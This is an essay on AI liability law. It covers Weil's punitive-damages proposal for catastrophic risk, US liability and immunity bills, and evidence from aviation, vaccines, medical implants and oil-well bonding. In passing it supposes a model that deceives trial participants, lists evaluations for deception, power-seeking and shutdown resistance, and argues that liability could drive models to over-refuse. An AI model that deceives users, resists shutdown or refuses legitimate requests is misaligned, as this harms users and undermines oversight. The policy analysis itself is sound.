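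In his examples, Weil charges the expected harm once, without dividing it by the probability of the accident. The clinical trial participants share $2 billion regardless of how likely the deception was. If the deception had a 1 percent chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay only $20 million for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion.

The formula supports either method, depending on how a jury interprets CT. Suppose the related accident causes $10 million of harm. Its expected harm before the release was 1 percent of that, or $100,000, so CP/CT is 100 and the award is $10 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT mostly means finding out how much compensable harm the system has done. On that reading, CP/CT is 1, the award is $100 million, and the developer's expected payment is $1 million, a hundredth of the risk. Only the $10 billion award serves the purpose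 Weil gives for the damages, because it raises the expected payment to $100 million, the full amount of the risk.

That award is already about as large as the biggest insurance policies Weil mentions. If the accident had a 0.1 percent chance instead of 1 percent, the award would have to be $100 billion. The court might be unable to collect that much, which is the problem punitive damages were supposed to solve.

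### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

To work out N, Weil would start with safety evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of following it, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum, since the evaluators will not have thought of every route. The evaluators would also look for more general signs of danger, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. Weil names METR and Apollo Research as organizations that might do this work.

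Under Weil's test, the jury should use the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the model, given the information that the developer had or should have had. After an accident, the developer will probably withdraw the system, so the remaining danger may be close to zero. The accident also shows that something was wrong with the system, but jurors should not assume that the developer knew this all along. N does not include dangers that no reasonable person could have suspected. The test brings back some of the inquiry into reasonableness that strict liability was meant to avoid.

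Jurors would have to choose between experts who disagree enormously. If one witness puts the chance of the $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the award in the example above could be anything from $1 billion to $100 billion. The award also depends on the value assigned to a life. Filan mentions that US agencies use roughly $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, before counting any future generations. Tort awards for deaths tend to use lower values, partly because they ignore what the victim's life was worth to the victim, which Weil would like to correct.

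Weil thinks the scheme can tolerate a lot of error. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so juries' estimates need only roughly track the risk without being consistently too high or too low. He adds that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. Both points are fair, but it is quite possible that juries' estimates would be consistently too low. Ramakrishnan notes that alumni of the frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organizations, and he supposes that many of them still hold shares or options in their old companies. The organizations also depend on the developers for access to models. Plaintiffs may therefore struggle to find a qualified witness willing to testify to a high estimate.

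### Legal limits on punitive damages

Under current law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that plaintiffs could seldom prove either against an AI developer. He would drop the requirement. Economists justify punitive damages by arguing that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can be true whether a developer is careful or reckless. Weil argues that state courts, state legislatures and Congress each have the power to make this change.

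The size of the punitive awards is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Weil's clinical trial participants would receive 200 times their compensatory damages. A limit of nine to one would cut the punitive total from $2 billion to $90 million, less than a twentieth of the expected harm. *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, set a limit of one to one, which would cut the total to $10 million. The *Exxon* limit is a rule of federal maritime law and does not bind a state court hearing an AI case, though a judge might use it as a benchmark.

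Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. A court may agree with him, but a legislature cannot help him much, because it can abolish the recklessness requirement but cannot waive a constitutional limit. His proposal depends on persuading judges to compare the punitive damages with the harm the developer risked. In the clinical trial, those amounts are equal. If judges consider only the $10 million of harm that actually happened, the punitive award will almost always seem wildly excessive.

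### Missing accidents and suppressed ones

Nobody can sue a developer until its model causes harm. A dangerous model might cause no harm until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage, and a developer that expected this would have little to fear from punitive damages. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if smaller accidents, or "warning shots", are unlikely to come before a catastrophe, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. To address this, he suggests requiring insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that the developer would start paying when it deployed the model.

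A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the clinical trial, it could add a filter that blocks lies to participants without changing what causes the system to lie. Weil designed the formula with this in mind. If the filter reduces the number of victims from 100 to 50, compensation falls to $5 million, but punitive damages stay at $2 billion and each victim's share of them doubles. The developer saves on punitive damages only by reducing N or, as Weil acknowledges, by preventing every compensable accident.

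That exception matters because a filter can also reduce the chance of any accident at all. If the jury always awards $2 billion, halving the chance of an accident halves what the developer expects to pay, even if the risk of catastrophe is unchanged. Dividing by the probability of the accident can correct this. In the simplified case, reducing the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the award from $10 billion to $20 billion, so the expected payment stays at $100 million. But the correction fails for very rare accidents. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the award would be $1 trillion, which no developer could be sure of paying. Weil grants that the cheapest precautions against small accidents might do little about large ones. He doubts this will be common, but says it might justify other policies.

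### Tort law as the centre of AI governance or a supplement

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role in their 2024 article. In Weil's summary, they saw it as mostly a "gap-filler" until the government sets up proper regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms and feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. They also worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that some developers would press on regardless of the legal risk.

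Weil proposes punitive damages to address the problem of large harms. He agrees that courts may be too slow, so he would have legislatures announce the rules in advance. Compulsory insurance would allow a more cautious insurer to stop a reckless developer. On innovation, he argues that a developer facing strict liability will abandon a project only if its risks exceed its benefits. If the public gains more from AI than developers can charge for, he thinks the government should subsidize the useful work directly instead of exempting developers from liability.

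Weil still leaves a good deal to regulation. Developers may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign state, even if they are liable for the consequences, so he would consider security rules and direct government help. Liability in one country also does little to restrain developers in another. Nor would it cover some indirect harms. For example, Meta might publish a model's weights, Chinese developers might learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI might then hurry to stay ahead and release a model that injures someone. No court would trace the injury back to Meta and hold it liable, which Weil takes as a reason to regulate open releases directly.

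In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are emerging, so he wants outside checks on developers as well as lawsuits based on negligence.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence, which can cover the decision to release a dangerous product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects juries to treat AI developers the same way. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and he thinks a developer that did so would risk punitive damages.

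Weil also worries that AI models are too opaque for a plaintiff to prove that a skipped test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often accept weaker proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

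This weakens Weil's argument but does not quite defeat it. A jury might well decide that releasing a very useful model was reasonable despite a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The developer would then owe nothing for the accidents that happened, whereas strict liability would make it pay.

Ramakrishnan's most persuasive objection is that a general rule of strict liability would discourage developers from providing benefits they aren't paid for. If a model taught a novice enough programming to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though the model did nothing except teach well. If the developer also had to pay whenever someone used an answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Weil's subsidies would not help much, because a subsidized developer would still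 save money by refusing. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will enact one so precise.

Weil's use of the abnormally dangerous category avoids part of this problem, since a programming tutor need not qualify. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether the category should include a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, which defenders also need. The doctrine has usually covered users of dangerous things, and courts have generally refused to extend it to sellers. It also tends to exclude activities in common use, and the use of powerful AI may soon be common.

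Strict liability could even encourage riskier releases. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, its records may show that a criminal used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the criminal used, so publishing protects the developer under both strict liability and negligence. Under negligence, though, the developer also risks a finding that publishing was careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a company less reason to take care than negligence does when the possible damages exceed its assets.

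These objections mostly concern strict liability, and a court or legislature could adopt Weil's punitive damages without it. Weil says they could apply in ordinary negligence cases. A developer whose model helped someone learn to program would then owe nothing, while one that carelessly released a deceptive model would pay both for the injuries it caused and for the catastrophe it risked. Estimating N and collecting very large awards would still be difficult.

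### Bills that would expand liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, is more conventional than Weil's proposal. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. State courts have left open whether AI systems are products, and the bill would settle that question for federal claims.

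The proposed AI LEAD Act would allow lawsuits against a developer on four grounds, which PolicyRisk lists as careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* describes the last of these as strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a jury could infer a defect from what happened, much as Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from a malfunction. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, even over harm that occurred before the bill became law. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against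 AI Developers*.

The bill would make cases like the chatbot lawsuits easier to win, but claimants would have to prove that the product caused their own injury. None of the bill's four grounds for suing would make developers pay for disasters that could have happened but did not.

The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, but WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action after the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on August 3, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

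State legislatures have concentrated on chatbots. California has enacted a law that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan also lists two proposals: a Michigan bill that would let minors harmed by such chatbots seek punitive damages, and a Florida bill that would let minors and their guardians sue for up to $10,000 per violation. None of these imposes strict liability for catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier model safety, did address catastrophes. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thought the bill fell short and argued that developers should be strictly liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

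The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a template that legislatures could enact. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would add strict liability for frontier developers while keeping negligence and product liability claims. Victims could bring class actions within six years of discovering an injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Developers could not force victims into arbitration or rely on liability waivers. The template would also void any contract that required another company to cover a frontier developer's liability. Without that rule, a developer could make its business customers pay for accidents and would have less reason to prevent them.

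Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a statute aimed at developers that avoid learning about their own risks. A developer that lost a tort case would pay extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or if it had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. If a developer that had hired no such experts caused a catastrophe, its directors and officers would be personally liable. Their savings would cover very little of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster, but the prospect of losing them might persuade a board to hire the experts.

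## Limits on liability and their record in aviation, vaccines and medical devices

Heavier liability can drive useful products off the market along with dangerous ones, because companies earn only part of what their products are worth to the public. Unpredictable awards make this worse. A small company might easily afford damages of $10 million a year but fail to find an insurer or a lender if a jury could award $1 billion. A large rival can survive the same verdict, so the threat of one may reduce the competition it faces.

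Software companies have mostly escaped this problem, protected by what Hyperdimensional calls a "liability wall". They sell products as is, under contracts that disclaim liability, and courts have struggled to decide what care a programmer owes to anyone else. Tort suits over AI could break through that wall and, on this view, halt the industry's dynamism. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) accepts that general law should apply to AI but argues that special penalties would deter people from using it and favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits.

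Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas at Austin School of Law, wants Congress to pass a statute that would pre-empt (override) state AI laws. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he calls lawsuits such as *Garcia* warranted but doubts that courts should set the rules while experts still disagree about safe practice. A judge with little technical knowledge could shape the whole industry by accident. State legislatures, which were considering most of the more than 1,000 AI bills then pending, may also lack the staff to enforce what they pass. Each state could read a phrase like "unreasonable risk" differently. Small developers lack the lawyers that large ones have to deal with this, and both may end up producing paperwork instead of safer models.

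Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that disagreement about the danger is a reason to rely on liability, because lawmakers need not settle the dispute first. He adds that basic negligence rules are already much the same across the states, and that strict liability does not tell developers what to do, so it cannot subject them to conflicting instructions from different states. He would accept federal liability rules but objects to a federal law that removes the states' rules without replacing them.

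Weil is right that strict liability avoids contradictory instructions, but states could still disagree about which models it covers, which losses count and how much a jury may award. A developer that sells nationwide could not know its total liability in advance. Frazier's worry about small companies carries less weight if the rule applies only to frontier developers, since few small companies can afford to train such models. Weil also thinks people exaggerate the threat to innovation, because a technology as valuable as AI would attract investment even if developers paid for the harm it caused. Older industries offer some evidence on whether liability slows innovation.

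### Liability costs and research spending

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared the liability costs and research spending of American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). At the average liability cost in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 percent. It raised spending at low and moderate costs but reduced it at very high ones. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as expected if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits over defective designs.

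The study compares companies that differed in many ways, and it measures their research spending, which need not have made anything safer. But it does count against the claim that any increase in liability reduces innovation. Frontier developers have so far faced suits over individual deaths and injuries, and their liability costs are probably still low relative to their research spending. A $10 billion punitive award, which Weil's scheme could produce, might well push even a rich developer into the range where higher liability reduces research spending.

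Liability can also encourage innovation by people who are not at risk of a lawsuit. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2017) examined state laws that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices after such laws passed, especially in fields where patients sued most often. Doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, and the limits weakened that demand.

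### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft, mostly private and business planes, in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability costs. Planes can fly for decades, so each year's sales added to the number that could lead to a lawsuit.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Replacing a part started a new 18-year period for that part. Cessna resumed production of piston-engine planes in 1996, and industry shipments recovered to about 2,800 aircraft in 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. The economy was also growing quickly in the late 1990s, and the earlier collapse had other causes, including recession and a large stock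 of used planes. Production figures alone therefore don't show how much of the recovery was due to the law.

The evidence on accidents is better. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft that had just passed the 18-year cutoff, when the manufacturer's liability ended, with aircraft that had not yet reached it. They found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was exempt. Pilots and owners also appeared to take more care. They could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay for a crash, so they had more reason to maintain the plane and avoid dangerous flights.

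This finding applies poorly to frontier AI because a pilot controls much of the risk of flying. Someone who uses a chatbot for medical advice has some control too, but the victims of a biological weapon built with a model's help have none. Congress made this distinction in the 1994 aviation law, which lets people who were not aboard the aircraft sue regardless of its age.

The time limit also left manufacturers fully liable for new designs, so they still had a reason to make them safe. An 18-year limit would give little protection to a developer that withdraws its models after a year or two. It could give more to a developer that publishes its models' weights, because people can keep running their copies indefinitely.

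### Vaccines

The vaccine industry came closer to losing an essential product. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) describes the episode. Between 1978 and 1981, people filed only nine product liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). By the mid-1980s they filed more than 200 a year, many of them claiming that the vaccine had disabled a child. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

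The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund that pays injured people whether or not the manufacturer did anything wrong. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. Before suing the manufacturer, a family must apply to the US Court of Federal Claims, which uses a table that lists recognized injuries and how soon after vaccination the symptoms must appear. If the injury fits the table, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The law limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. A family that rejects the result can still sue in an ordinary court on some grounds, such as a contaminated batch, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that families cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

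The 1986 law kept manufacturers in the market, but its effect on research is harder to isolate. Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined the law together with two policies that increased demand for particular vaccines. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. This estimate combines all three policies, so it does not show how much liability protection alone would have achieved.

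Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her *Bruesewitz* dissent that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improve their designs as science advances. The history of the pertussis vaccine doesn't clearly support either side. American regulators approved a version with fewer side effects for use in infants in 1996, ten years after the law passed, but Japan had used similar vaccines since 1981. Several years of heavy litigation before the law passed had not brought the safer design to American infants either.

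Like a frontier model, a vaccine benefits people who never paid for it, in its case by slowing the spread of disease, so its maker cannot charge for everything it contributes. But the Food and Drug Administration approves each vaccine for a specific use after clinical trials, and most of the possible injuries are known well enough to list in a table, which nobody could do for a model that answers medical questions, writes software and carries out tasks online. Frontier developers also have much more reason to stay in business than Lederle's competitors had. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions reports from May 2026 that Anthropic was raising $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion.

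### Medical implants and their suppliers

Makers of medical implants lost access to materials because suppliers were sued over other companies' implants. In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon made by the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold only the raw material, worth a few cents per implant. Suits over silicone breast implants threatened other suppliers at about the same time. DuPont won nearly all its cases, but it decided that such a small market was not worth the legal expense and stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Other large suppliers also withdrew.

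In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after the suppliers' legal risk jumped in 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to the others. The suppliers' patents for polymers did not change significantly, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from most of these suits if they did not make or sell the implant and their material met the agreed specifications.

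Of the older cases, this one is the most like the sale of a frontier model to other businesses. A developer that sells the same model to banks, schools and hospitals may refuse to serve hospitals if they bring in 1 percent of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, even if the model saves lives there. The developer would go on training frontier models, and the loss would fall on medical start-ups and their patients. The comparison is limited because DuPont knew little about how Vitek designed its implants, while a developer decides how its model behaves and can often change that behaviour after the sale. Protecting a developer from liability for errors a hospital had introduced would resemble the 1998 law, but protecting it from liability for faults in its own training would go much further.

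Liability has tended to improve products when their makers could redesign them and earned enough from them to justify the effort, as many of the manufacturers in Viscusi and Moore's study apparently did. It drove products from the market when expected damages exceeded what the seller could earn and no affordable redesign would have stopped the lawsuits. The makers of the DTP vaccine were in that position, as was DuPont, which could not redesign an implant that another company made.

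Most of the people injured in these industries were customers, patients or passengers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces add to the effect of liability in such accidents, because buyers avoid products they believe are dangerous. Market forces do too little to deter catastrophes that hurt people outside the market. A limit on liability that worked tolerably well for small planes could therefore leave a frontier developer with very little reason to prevent a pandemic.

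### Immunity in return for transparency

Some legislators would protect AI developers from lawsuits if the developers published information about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill to do this, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on June 12, 2025. It would cover errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, is using it to serve a client. If a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumour, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer, even if the developer had been careless. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

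In return, the developer would have to publish a description, at least as rigorous as those of its peers, of the model's training data, testing and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance it gives to human raters. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason each time. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the model to fail. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm caused by its failure to update.

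Senator Lummis's office denies in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this amounts to "blanket immunity". The bill is narrow in that it would not affect claims over chatbots' conversations with teenagers or a terrorist's use of a model. But where the immunity applies, it does so regardless of who was hurt. If an engineer used a faulty model to design a bridge and it collapsed, an injured passer-by could not sue the developer either.

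The developer would still have some reason to improve its product, since doctors who carried the whole risk would look for accurate models, much as they looked for safer devices in Galasso and Luo's study. But doctors can check only a model's answers and would depend on the developer to fix the model. The bill had no cosponsors and saw no action after its introduction, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025).

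An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), went further by protecting developers from liability for disasters, which it calls critical harms. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model.

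Under this bill, a careless developer could be liable for an accident that injured 99 people but not for the same kind of accident if it injured 100. The protocol would have to describe how the developer tests for danger, but the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests and no level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back. A developer could lose its protection by skipping an expensive test it had promised to run, but would keep it if it had never promised the test. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify more easily by agreeing to follow certain EU requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Neither route requires a favourable result.

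Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Lior told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI, and Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". In May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had simply said nothing about it when testifying for the bill. This is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", which Transformer quoted.

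The state senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. That law requires independent third-party audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Both immunity bills differ from the vaccine law, which let injured people claim from a fund in place of suing. Even the cap on nuclear operators' liability came with compulsory insurance. Under SB 3444, a careless developer would have published a protocol but paid its victims nothing.

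### Federal pre-emption at the end of 2026

Frazier wrote while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that state laws like Colorado's AI Act are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

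None of these moves is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original, so federal pressure may have changed a state's law without pre-empting it.

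The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their earlier draft. The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, attacked the bill's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one standard for all 50 states and that conflicting rules cost small businesses the most.

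Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The National Governors Association also wants states to keep their authority over consumers, workers and children, while the federal government oversees national and international risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

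The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law, which ordinarily includes negligence and product liability, so lawsuits like *Raine* could probably continue. It is less clear whether the Act would preserve a state law that imposed strict liability only on frontier developers. Such a law is not generally applicable, but it also does not require transparency, audits or incident reports. A developer challenging it would have to persuade a court that a duty to pay damages is a new obligation in one of those areas.

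## Why liability weakens when losses exceed a company's assets

A strict liability law can make a developer owe the full cost of a disaster, but victims can collect only what the developer has. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a company behaves. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

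### Why the developer skips the testing

In the testing example, a model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a $50 billion loss, and $20 million of extra testing would halve that chance. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has $5 billion in assets. The testing still prevents $25 million of expected harm a year. But if the disaster happens, the developer loses $5 billion and the victims bear the other $45 billion. Halving the chance therefore saves the developer only 0.0005 × $5 billion = $2.5 million in expected losses a year, so it will not spend $20 million on the testing. The testing would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $40 billion to lose.

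A judgment-proof company also takes on projects that it should drop. Suppose the model earns $30 million a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the testing, it costs society $45 million a year ($20 million for the tests and $25 million in remaining expected harm), so it should not be released. But the developer skips the testing, expects to lose $5 million a year to lawsuits, and releases the model for an expected annual profit of $25 million.

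Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives such a company more reason to take care than strict liability does, and Shavell's model shows why. A careful company owes nothing under negligence, so testing removes the developer's whole expected payment of $5 million instead of half of it. That saving is still too small to justify testing for the developer with $5 billion, but a company with $20 billion would now buy the testing. This result depends on courts recognizing proper care. It also assumes that a careless developer pays for every disaster, including the half that testing would not have prevented, but a plaintiff who has to prove that testing would have made a difference might well lose.

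Trout describes a complication, first noticed by the economist T. Randolph Beard, that strengthens the incentive to take precautions. A company that expects to lose everything in an accident gets its precautions at a discount, because the money it spends on them would otherwise have gone to the victims. For rare disasters the discount is trivial, about $10,000 a year in the testing example.

### Why full insurance works, and why nobody buys it voluntarily

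A policy for the whole $50 billion restores the incentive if the insurer can see whether the developer does the testing. Testing then cuts the yearly premium from $50 million to $25 million, so the developer buys it, as it would if it had $50 billion of its own at risk. The developer also drops the model that earns $30 million a year, because the premium and the testing together cost $45 million.

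The developer has no reason to buy this policy unless someone requires it to. It pays $45 million a year if it is insured and careful, but expects to lose only $5 million if it is uninsured and careless. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that victims now bear. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average profit never buys cover for losses larger than its assets. A company that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if its assets are above a certain level. The law therefore has to require cover, as most US states do for car owners.

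An insurance requirement can make developers less careful if the insurer cannot observe their testing, a problem known as moral hazard. Without insurance, a developer would spend $2 million on a precaution that halved the risk, because doing so would reduce its expected liability by $2.5 million. If the developer were fully insured at a flat premium, it would skip the precaution.

Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A rule that the developer hold $50 billion would exclude a company that could easily afford to pay for the $25 million of harm its model is expected to cause each year. Shavell's earlier article also considers making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly, and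 threatening managers with prison. Prison deters managers even when their company has no more money to lose, but it is expensive for society. Direct regulation can force the developer to do the testing. But if the developer only has to follow the rules, it still doesn't pay for the remaining $25 million of expected harm, so it may release a model that does more harm than good.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

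Companies can deliberately make themselves judgment-proof by moving dangerous work into a small, separate firm. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), using data on American industries from 1967 to 1980. The number of small firms grew faster in more hazardous industries, and Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20 percent. They inferred the motive from this growth, so their estimate is less convincing than a study of what happened when a government took away the advantage.

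Texas let some oil and gas producers operate without posting a full bond for their wells. An operator that goes bankrupt may leave behind unplugged wells, which can pollute groundwater until the state plugs them. According to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), the state faced more than 16,000 abandoned wells, at a cost of $4,000 to $5,000 each. Operators were supposed to provide financial security, but one with an acceptable environmental record could pay a $100 annual fee instead, and others could pay 3 percent of the bond's value or offer a claim on their equipment.

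A law passed that June ended the cheap alternatives. It required operators to have either a bond, under which a private company promises to pay if the operator does not, or a letter of credit from a bank. The House's version of the bill set the amount at $25,000 for an operator with ten or fewer wells. Plugging ten wells would have cost $40,000 to $50,000, so the security would have covered at least half the cost. Premiums depended on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

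In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of Texas's bond requirement by using its staggered introduction. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and operators could not change them, so for a year Boomhower could compare similar companies with and without bonds in the same month. As a check, the paper's online appendix compares Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which did not change its rules at that time.

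Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28.3 percent went out of business in the year the requirement took effect, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose from 7.0 to 7.1 percent. The smallest 80 percent of operators cut their output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Their output did not change measurably at licence renewal in the years before and after, so renewal itself probably did not cause the drop. Small operators also sold or transferred many of their leases, and most of the lost production went to larger operators with better environmental records.

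The environment benefited. The number of unplugged wells abandoned each month by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent per lease. Large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, as expected if they already had enough assets to pay for the damage they caused. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent after Boomhower adjusted for the trend in Louisiana.

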